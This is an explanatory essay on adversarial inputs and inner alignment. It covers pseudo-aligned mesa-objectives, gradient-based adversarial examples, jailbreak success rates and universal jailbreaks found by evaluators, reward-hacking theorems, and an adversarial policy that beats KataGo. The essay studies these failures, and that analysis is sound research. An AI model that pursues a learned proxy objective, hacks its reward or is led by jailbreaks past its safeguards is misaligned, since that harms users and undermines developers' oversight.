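# Adversarial inputs and whether a learned system can be aligned on every possible input

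## Training objectives, learned objectives and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input that someone has chosen or built to make a machine-learning system fail. The classic example is a photograph that looks ordinary to a person but that an image classifier assigns to the wrong class with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported such images for deep networks, the many-layered systems behind most current AI. The equivalent for language models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

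These failures matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A network can do its task almost perfectly on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that someone constructs. Some people infer from this that no finite system produced by training can have an objective that matches its training objective on every input. Stating that argument properly requires terms from research on the internals of trained networks and on attacks against them.

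### Selection by score

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is represented by 30,000 numbers, and the task is to find a good map from these to 0 for "dog" or 1 for "cat". The developer collects labelled pictures and chooses a loss function (also called a cost function), which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Afterwards the developer measures performance on separate test pictures, because a network could score perfectly on the training pictures by memorising them.

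The training objective is the measure by which training selects one system over another. For a classifier it is low loss, and for an agent that acts in an environment it is usually expected reward. The objective affects the system only through scores on training examples, so two networks that give the same answers on every training example get the same score, even if they would answer differently on other inputs. Once training stops, the objective has no further effect, and the system's output on a given input depends only on its parameters.

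### A criterion inside the network

Most discussion of whether a trained system's objective matches its training objective goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone don't show that a system is an optimizer, because the definition concerns its internal mechanism. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. An ordinary image classifier generally runs no such search either.

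A network could, however, run a search of its own, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. There are then two criteria in play. Hubinger and colleagues call the one that training uses the base objective and the one that the trained network uses the mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below". The plainer terms are training objective and learned objective. If the network is ideally good at its internal search, the relation between them is

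$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

A network with parameters $\theta$ arrives at the policy $\pi_\theta$ (a rule for acting) that does best by its learned objective. Training picks the parameters whose policy does best by the training objective. This criterion doesn't include the learned objective, so training selects for the policy, whatever objective produced it.

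Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. Suppose the reward depends on the lamp, and only the button can light it during training. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so training does not favour either.

They therefore define robustly aligned systems as those with learned objectives that "robustly agree with the base objective across distributions". A distribution is a way of drawing inputs, such as the mix of situations met in training. In a pseudo-aligned system, the learned objective matches the training objective on the data used so far, but can't be relied on to match it on data that comes later. Later data includes data from testing, deployment and any further training.

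In the standard toy example, an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same scores. The agent then enters a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If it reliably goes to the blue door, it is robustly aligned. If it reliably goes to the red objects, it was already pseudo-aligned in training and is now competently pursuing the wrong objective. If it wanders aimlessly, its ability has not carried over to the new maze, and its behavior is little evidence about its objective.

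In 2019 this was mostly theory, and Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in more advanced systems. There is now at least one detailed example, in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The network had no built-in planning procedure. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of units in it, called path channels, that represent the future moves of the boxes and the player. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets and prunes them at obstacles. When several paths compete, the strongest suppresses the rest. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

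The network's internal value also differs from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so an internal value that matched the reward would fall as a path gets longer, but the value in the path channels doesn't depend on length. The network still mostly takes the shorter path, because a shorter path connects box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two paths. They call the mismatch benign, which seems right, but it is still a gap between the training objective and the learned one, and ordinary levels would rarely expose it.

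Even when a network does search, the search may not determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which earlier work had shown to look ahead. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which the middle layers ranked the winning move first but the final output favoured another, often quieter, move. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions. When they steered the network away from its late-layer preference for safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. So for some real networks "the learned objective" is an idealisation, because the output comes from a search plus other learned tendencies that can outweigh it.

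### A worked example with 10,000 pixels

Adversarial inputs are easiest to understand in a classifier simple enough to work through by hand. Take a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, so 10,000 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i .$$

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Suppose every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a cat scores +0.5.

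Suppose every pixel shifts by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. (This ignores pixels already at pure black or white.) If each pixel moves against its weight's sign, it lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all 10,000 pixels together lower it by 1.0. The score falls from +0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier's answer changes to "dog", although a person would still see the same cat.

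Random shifts of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel, each contribution is still 0.0001 in size, but about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, which gives 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. Changing the classification from cat to dog would take a sum fifty times that size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the chance of that below one in 10<sup>540</sup>. Testing the classifier on copies of the cat image with random noise would therefore almost certainly not reveal the failure.

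Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general version. With $n$ pixels, weights of average size $m$ and a shift of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the score can move by $\varepsilon m n$. The change to any single pixel stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the picture is, while the effect on the score grows with $n$. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a formula for the input that exactly reverses a linear classifier's score:

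$$x' = x-\frac{2\,|w^{\top}x|\;\operatorname{sign}(w^{\top}x)\,\operatorname{sign}(w)}{\lVert w\rVert_1}.$$

Here $w^{\top}x$ is the score and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the cat example that sum is 100, so the formula gives a shift of 2 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.01 per pixel, the same as before.

The effect is just as strong on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the original images wrong and 99% of the images shifted by the sign method. The shift was much larger than in the cat example, a quarter of the full brightness range per pixel, but people can still read the shifted digits easily.

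Nearly the same attack works on deep networks, although they are not linear. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial inputs and alignment, explains that the calculus that makes networks trainable also makes them easy to attack. Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower it, and an attacker can use the same method to adjust an image's pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raised the loss. A deep network trained to recognize digits misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

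They took this as evidence that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts some doubt on that explanation. It reports that the networks it examined are markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random directions, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The linear example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it may not fully explain why deep networks fail.

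### Training against an adversary

An obvious response is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which the system fails and training it on them. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise added instead left the rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, as one would expect from the cat example.

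Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In this objective, an example $x$ with its correct label $y$ comes from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The adversary may add any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than 0.01. The changed versions $x+\delta$ make up the example's perturbation set. For the inner maximum, the adversary finds the allowed change that makes the loss $L$ on this example as large as possible, given the parameters $\theta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages those worst losses over the data. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the $\theta$ that makes this average as small as possible.

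For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution, the sign shift. Nobody can write down the solution for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by taking many small steps that increase the loss, pulling the input back into the allowed set after each one. When they started from 100,000 random points around the same picture, they kept ending at similar losses, which suggests that the search finds something close to the worst input. They acknowledge that isolated, much worse points could still exist. Adversarial training therefore trains the network on the worst input the search found, which may not be the worst in the allowed set.

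### Average case, worst case and jailbreaks

Average-case performance is how well a system does on average on inputs drawn from some distribution. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging input in some set. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in that set, so it means little unless the set is specified. The formula of Mądry and colleagues combines the two by taking the worst change to each example and then averaging over examples.

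A model can do well on one measure and fail almost completely on the other, as with the one that misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of adversarial ones. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* suggested that this may happen because adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet they lie close to virtually every test case, somewhat as there are rational numbers close to every real number.

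The allowed set is much harder to define for language models. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons. The survey *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a procedure that aims to induce a safety-aligned model to violate its safety policies. The attacker turns a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt, and succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The new prompt can look nothing like the original, so there is no limit comparable to "within 0.01 per pixel". A jailbreak is therefore an adversarial input only in the broad sense that someone built it to cause a failure. The attacker may know the model's weights or, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes, may only be able to send prompts and observe outputs.

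Average jailbreak success rates for current models look fairly low, but an attacker can try repeatedly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which they may well not be, a rate of 1.4% would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about fifty attempts.

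Evaluators who search for worst-case inputs have usually found them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found one in every system it tested. A later test had more mixed results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The attacks found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in every domain at a cost of $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. It cautions that this does not certify either model as safe, since it ran only a selection of attacks. The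 results also describe whole products rather than models alone, because the safeguards include filters and monitors around the model as well as its own training to refuse.

The argument about alignment combines these findings with the 2019 definitions. Robust alignment requires the learned objective to agree with the training objective across distributions, and the definition doesn't rule out a distribution made up entirely of adversarial inputs. If every trained network has such inputs, there may be no robustly aligned system. Whether this follows depends on what "agree" means, and on whether a system that has been fooled has a different objective as a result.

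## What agreement on every input could mean

After defining pseudo-alignment, Hubinger and colleagues add that for a pseudo-aligned system "there will be environments in which the base and mesa- objectives diverge". The argument from adversarial inputs relies on the converse, that a single input on which the two objectives diverge is enough to make a well-trained network pseudo-aligned. Its other premise is that every trained network has such an input.

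Suppose both premises are true, and take two agents trained in mazes with red doors. The first goes to the door whatever its colour, except in one maze in a billion, where an unusual pattern of floor tiles makes its learned objective rank an empty corner above the door. The second goes to red objects, so it fails whenever the doors are blue. Both are pseudo-aligned, and so is every other agent that did well in training. "Pseudo-aligned" then means only "did well in training", so it can't mark the difference between these two agents that it was meant to mark.

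The word "robustly" in the 2019 definition suggests some tolerance for rare exceptions, though Hubinger and colleagues don't say how much. But they also write that a network that cannot represent its training objective faithfully can at best be approximately aligned, and they class approximate alignment as a kind of pseudo-alignment. By that standard, even a small approximation error keeps a system from counting as robustly aligned.

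A standard that nothing meets can still be useful as an ideal, just as straightness is a useful ideal even though no drawn line is perfectly straight. But it then matters how far a system falls short, which a yes-or-no definition doesn't measure.

### Whether the two objectives can be compared at all

A different objection would rule out robust alignment even for a network with no adversarial inputs. Spencer Becker-Kahn makes it in *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*. Training compares whole systems, so the training objective $f$ takes a system and returns a number. The learned objective $g$ compares options inside one system, such as the routes a maze agent is considering, so it takes an option and returns a number:

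$$f:S\to\mathbb{R},\qquad g:\Sigma\to\mathbb{R}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of systems that training could produce, and $\Sigma$ is the set of options that one such system searches, so the two are in general different. Asking whether $f$ and $g$ agree is like asking whether the world ranking of chess players agrees with one player's ranking of moves. Becker-Kahn concludes that robust alignment is at best a very odd special case and at worst impossible.

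The formula in the 2019 paper seems to avoid the objection because both of its objectives score policies, but this assumes that the system ranks complete policies. The paper defines the system as choosing among "possible outputs", and the Sokoban network extends paths through the level it is given. So the mismatch is real, but it may be easy to fix, and Becker-Kahn allows that someone could define the comparison case by case.

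One of several readers who replied in the comments imagined two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each uses its preferences to choose among its own actions, and the two robots have different actions available. By Becker-Kahn's reasoning, nobody could call them misaligned with each other, although they are plainly pushing the same world in different directions. The commenter proposed giving each robot a utility function over states of the world and comparing the two functions.

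Another reader gave the example of a table of expected rewards for each action in a problem with only three states, trained until the numbers stop changing. The reader asked how this system had failed to learn its training objective. The table scores actions while the training objective scores the whole table, so a translation between them is still necessary. With only three states, the translation is trivial and there are no unfamiliar inputs.

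The most detailed reply translates both objectives into scores for outputs. Suppose that on input $x$ the system $m$ picks the option $\sigma$ with the highest internal score $g_x(\sigma)$, and that a map $\varphi$ turns options into outputs. Suppose also that the training objective is an average, over a distribution $\nu$ of inputs, of a score $u^*(x,o)$ for giving output $o$ on input $x$. Then

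$$m(x)=\varphi\Big(\arg\max_{\sigma} g_x(\sigma)\Big),\qquad f(m)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\big[u^*(x,m(x))\big],\qquad u_m(x,o)=\max_{\sigma:\,\varphi(\sigma)=o} g_x(\sigma).$$

The last expression gives each output the score of the best internal option that leads to it. If the maze agent considers three routes to the blue door, with internal scores of 3, 5 and 4, and one route to a red vase, with a score of 7, then $u_m$ is 5 for the door and 7 for the vase. The training score $u^*$ is 1 for the door and 0 for the vase. Both functions now score outputs, but only $u^*$ ranks the door above the vase.

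The repair works only if the training objective is an average of scores for single outputs, each option corresponds to an output, and the system finds its highest-scoring option or something close to it. The first condition holds for ordinary training on labelled examples, but not if the developer also penalises large weights, since that penalty depends on the network's internals. Another commenter proposed asking whether the system would do better as measured by $f$ if someone swapped its learned objective for a different one. As that commenter acknowledged, this requires a goal that can be separated cleanly from the search procedure. The chess network whose late layers override its own look-ahead suggests that some real systems don't have such a goal.

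Objectives can also differ in what they score. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which the proposal for the repair cites, distinguishes actions, observations, states of the environment and internal states of the agent. An agent that scores its own observations could score a convincing picture of a door as highly as a real door. Translating its scores into scores for outputs makes a comparison possible, but the result depends on what the agent expects each output to lead to.

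A further difficulty, which matters more for adversarial inputs, is that the average $f$ fixes $u^*$ only on inputs that $\nu$ can produce. Changing $u^*$ on all other inputs would leave every system's training score the same. We therefore can't tell from the training scores whether a system agrees with its training objective on an input that training could never have produced. Someone has to extend the objective to that input. This is easy for the maze, because the designer wrote the rule as "1 for reaching a door", which applies to blue doors too. It is much harder when the objective is a set of human ratings and nobody has rated anything similar.

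### Five readings, tried on the maze

With both objectives in the same form, "agree on an input $x$" has at least five possible meanings:

1. Identical function: $u_m(x,o)=u^*(x,o)$ for every output $o$.
2. Same ranking: the two functions put the outputs in the same order, including ties.
3. Same best action: any output that $u_m$ ranks top is also one that $u^*$ ranks top.
4. Bounded loss: the output scores at most $b$ less than the best available one, so $\max_o u^*(x,o)-u^*(x,m(x))\le b$.
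5. Never unacceptable: the output is not one of those that must not happen at all.

Suppose an agent in a maze can go to a blue door, go to a red vase, or stay put. The training objective gives 1 for going to the door and 0 for the other two options.

A learned objective that gives 10 for the door and 0 otherwise is not identical to this, yet an agent that picks its highest-scoring option behaves the same way under either. Identity also depends on arbitrary choices. If we add 1 to every score in mazes that come up half the time and subtract 1 in the rest, every system's average stays the same, so $f$ doesn't determine which function the learned one should be identical to.

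Now suppose the learned objective gives 1 for the door, 0.5 for the vase and 0 for staying put. Its ranking differs from that of the training objective, which treats the last two as equal, but the best action is the same. If someone bricks up the door, the agent goes to the vase and loses nothing under the training objective, which scores every remaining option at 0.

The harmless-looking preference for the vase starts to matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one corridor leads to the door with probability 0.6 and otherwise nowhere, while a second leads to the door with probability 0.4 and otherwise to the vase. Under the training objective, the first corridor scores 0.6 and the second 0.4. Under the learned objective, the first still scores 0.6, but the second scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent takes the wrong one. Two objectives can therefore agree on the best of several certain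 outcomes and still disagree about gambles among them.

The agent that seeks red objects fails the first three readings in the original maze, and its loss there is 1, the largest possible. When the only scores are 0 and 1, any bound below 1 requires the best action, while a bound of 1 permits every action. Bounded loss becomes useful when scores are graded. If each step lowers the score by 0.01, an agent that reaches the door by a route five steps too long has missed the best action, but its loss is only 0.05, which is within a bound of 0.1.

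The fifth reading requires someone to list the unacceptable outputs. Walking up to a red vase is useless but presumably acceptable, while opening a red valve that floods the building is not. The training objective gives 0 both for flooding the building and for standing still, and it would score flooding higher if that were the only way to reach the door. So the fifth reading isn't simply the weakest of the five, because a system can satisfy the other four and fail this one, unless the training objective scores every unacceptable output more than $b$ below the best available.

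The first three readings compare two objectives, so they apply only to systems that have a learned objective. The last two set a standard for outputs, so they also apply to a classifier that runs no search, and they are closer to what people usually want from a safe system. Evan Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described the real problem as models taking actions so bad that later feedback cannot correct them. That concern is closest to the fifth reading and hardly applies to a rare detour of five steps.

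### Every string, or every history

The range of inputs has to be defined as carefully as the word "agree". It could be everything the system can accept, such as every array of pixels or every string of text. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10<sup>24,082</sup> forms, and nearly all of them look like static. There is no correct answer to whether static is a cat or a dog, so agreement on most of this range means nothing until someone stipulates an answer. If the task is to reach a door, an array of pixels alone also doesn't contain a door to reach.

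The other range is every history the world could produce, where a history includes what the system observes, what it has done and what is actually in front of it. The maze objective always has a value over this range, because the agent either reaches a door or doesn't. If images can reach the system only through a camera, the range also excludes pictures that no camera would ever record. But an attacker who can upload files can supply any array, and a chatbot's users can type any string up to its length limit, so the histories of these systems include all of those inputs.

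Two histories can also produce the same input. Suppose the blue rectangle at the end of the corridor is a door in one history and a painting of a door in the other, and the camera records the same pixels in both. If the real door in the second maze is down another corridor, the best action differs between the two histories, and no system that sees only the picture, not even an infinitely large network, can reliably choose correctly in both. A system can therefore fail to take the best action every time simply because the input contains too little information, and such a failure is poor evidence about what the system is pursuing.

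Restricting the range to the training distribution would leave out too much, although it would avoid these problems. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked why the standard mathematical bounds on how well a model does on new samples aren't enough. Hubinger replied that the bounds assume new samples come from the same distribution as the training data, which in practice they don't, if only because the date changes. Even a system that keeps learning after release has to act on each new data point before it can train on it. A useful range therefore has to be wider than the training data but narrower than every conceivable input.

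### A theorem about rankings without exceptions

There is a precise result on what happens when one demands agreement without exceptions and then narrows the range. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied agents that optimise a proxy, a stand-in for the reward their designers really care about. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

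$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the score on one function never lowers it on the other. This is a little weaker than requiring both functions to rank the policies identically, because one function may give two policies the same score where the other scores one of them higher. Two uninteresting kinds of pair are always unhackable: equivalent pairs, which rank all the policies identically, and trivial pairs, in which one function gives every policy the same score.

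Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms. The kitchen's true reward is only 1, so it can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts.

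That safety no longer holds if the robot may randomize. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures. A policy that cleans the whole house with probability 5/12 and otherwise does nothing has a true expected reward of 3 × 5/12 = 1.25, but an expected proxy reward of 2 × 5/12, or about 0.83. The proxy therefore ranks the attic-only policy higher, even though that policy has the lower true reward.

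The number 5/12 comes from the proof idea of Skalse and colleagues, which is to mix the best and worst policies in every proportion. Here the best policy cleans everything and the worst cleans nothing. Cleaning only the attic is as good as a mixture that cleans everything one third of the time by the true reward, and half the time by the proxy. Any mixture between one third and one half, such as 5/12, is therefore better than cleaning only the attic by the true reward but worse by the proxy. Avoiding such reversals requires both functions to put every policy at the same point between worst and best, which means they rank all policies identically.

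This version of the proof requires an agent that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. For agents without memory, which choose afresh in each state, Skalse and colleagues use geometry. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, much as the cat classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixels. If two such sums increase in different directions, a step in some direction raises one and lowers the other. Any set of policies with some volume has room for a small step of this kind. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, the only unhackable pairs are therefore the trivial and the equivalent ones. The same is true if we consider only policies that score close to the best, because that set also has volume.

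For a finite set of policies, however, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies in the set behave differently. The proof gradually changes one function and stops when some pair of policies is tied and any further change would reverse their ranking. In the cleaning example, lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 to 0 doesn't reverse the ranking of any two of the robot's eight choices. Below 0, cleaning both the kitchen and the attic would count as worse than cleaning the attic alone.

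The theorem applies to any two reward functions, so one could take them to be a training objective and a learned objective. It doesn't rule out agreement between them, since equivalent pairs exist. It shows that a condition that sounds weaker than ranking policies identically becomes identical ranking when it must hold over every stochastic policy. The theorem is about sets of policies rather than inputs, so it is only a precedent for the argument about adversarial inputs. It is still a good one, because the condition allows no useful differences in ranking over all stochastic policies but allows some when the set of policies is smaller.

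The amount of middle ground depends on which policies remain. A computer stores probabilities to finite precision, so strictly speaking its policies form a finite set, but they lie so close together that a partner function could differ only very slightly before the order of some pair reversed. The eight choices of rooms are far apart, so they allow a partner function to differ more.

Later work has mostly loosened the requirement. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even when no learner would encounter it. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy may give a low score to solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find a solution while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true rewards differ by less than some $\varepsilon$. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the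 definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes that reward hacking should mean true reward falling below a threshold, which is similar to the bounded-loss reading.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but applies it to only two policies, the one that is optimal for the learned reward and a reference policy. Its proof that the learned reward is unhackable on this set means that optimising the learned reward won't produce a policy worse than the reference. The proof doesn't cover any other policy that training might pass through or stop at.

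## Whether a fooled system has a different objective

The argument from adversarial inputs has four steps:

1. Every trained system has adversarial inputs.
2. On those inputs, the system's behaviour departs from its training objective.
3. Such a departure shows that its learned objective differs from its training objective.
4. So no learned system has an objective that agrees with its training objective on every input.

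Step 1 is partly a mathematical question, with proofs on one side and counterexamples on the other. Even if step 1 is true, the conclusion also depends on steps 2 and 3. Step 3 looks doubtful because a system can have the right objective and still make mistakes, just as a chess player who is trying to win can walk into a trap.

### Failures of competence and failures of objective

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, described two ways a trained system can do badly in a new situation. Its capabilities may not carry over, as with a maze agent that wanders aimlessly, or they may carry over while its objective doesn't, as with an agent that heads straight for red objects. Mikulik suggested describing robustness along two axes, capability and alignment, instead of a single scale. More robust capabilities are then not always better, since a system with the wrong objective may do less damage if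 its capabilities fail in new situations. Mikulik acknowledged that there is no obvious way to measure the two axes.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* separates capability robustness from objective robustness. It treats inner alignment (a match between the learned and training objectives of a system that searches) as sufficient but not necessary for objective robustness. A system that runs no search can therefore still fail in its objective, by competently doing the wrong thing. One reader doubted that the two kinds of robustness separate cleanly, because they expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and network capacity.

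Commenters on *2-D Robustness* disagreed about whether adversarial inputs cause failures of capability or of objective. One asked for an example of a capability failure that isn't also an objective failure, and another offered a fooled image classifier, because it has no learned objective to be wrong. The first asked why this wasn't an objective failure, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. Someone replied that, to the extent that it isn't a capability problem, it is a case of Goodharting, or optimising a measure that doesn't fully capture what people want. Training made the classifier's loss on ordinary pictures as low as it could, but that loss never rewarded resistance to attacks. On this view, the classifier has departed from its developers' wishes but not from its training objective, so step 2 fails.

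The same reply contains a clearer example of incompetence. Some robots plan by searching for movements that score well on a reward function written by a programmer. In unfamiliar settings they often score badly on that function because the search can't find a good plan. The robot's objective is written in its code, so anyone can check that it hasn't changed. Step 3 is therefore false as a general rule, and the remaining question is which failures it fits.

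### Classifiers and fragile features

An ordinary classifier runs no search, so under the 2019 definition, step 3 as written can't apply to it. A looser version can, because the classifier may have learned to detect something that merely appears alongside cats in the training pictures, much as the maze agent learned to seek red.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found good evidence for this. They define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an input and returns a number. With labels $y=+1$ for cats and $y=-1$ for dogs, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$:

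$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Suppose a faint texture measures +0.5 in cat pictures and −0.5 in dog pictures, and an attacker can move that measurement by 1 without visibly changing the picture. The first expectation is then 0.5 and the second is −0.5, so the texture is a good clue in ordinary pictures but a misleading one in attacked pictures. Training to reduce the average loss on ordinary pictures does not penalize a system for using the texture.

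Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the altered pictures look normal but have the wrong labels. They then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

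In a harsher version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test pictures correctly. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added, which means that those patterns also help to identify the classes in ordinary pictures. The original classifier was relying on these useful patterns, and the attacker fooled it by adding them to pictures of other classes.

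This favours treating some adversarial failures as failures of a learned proxy, but later work complicates this explanation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the fragile features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They call the features shortcuts specific to one way of training. That weakens the claim that the features are real properties of the pictures, though such a shortcut is still a kind of proxy. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that fragile and robust features are related, and that attacks built on robust classifiers transfer better to other networks. So a network may not contain a separate set of bad features that could be removed.

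Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different main cause. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it can keep separate, so they interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that changing robustness, through adversarial training, changed superposition. If they are right, many of these failures come from interference between features, which is closer to incompetence than to a wrong objective.

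Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, argue that there are two kinds of failure and offer a way to tell them apart. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changes the copies' average answer, the attack has probably faked a feature of the data. If the average hardly moves, the attack has found a weakness specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug. Their measure of this change is about 0 for a bug and about 1 when the copies' answers differ as much between the original and altered pictures as between ordinary pictures from the two classes.

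When each pixel could change by at most 3 of the 255 brightness steps, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did. So attacks under the tighter limit often exploit blind spots, while those under the looser limit nearly always forge features. In another test, Crawford and colleagues built pictures that fooled one network but not retrained copies of it, then applied random crops, small rotations and colour changes. The fooled network returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks. A failure that such small changes usually correct, and that retrained copies don't share, is poor evidence of a stable proxy. Crawford and colleagues caution that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds of attack.

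### A Go program that expects to win

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, fits the 2019 definitions better than a classifier does. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and a search uses both to choose a move. Programmers wrote the search, but the network learned the estimates that the search uses to rank moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to beat the Go program KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. While planning, the attacker ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

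The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. These were wins only under computer Go rules, which count stray stones that human players would normally agree are dead. Whether KataGo departed from its objective therefore depends on which rules define that objective. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo trained and played these games under the computer rules. They then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

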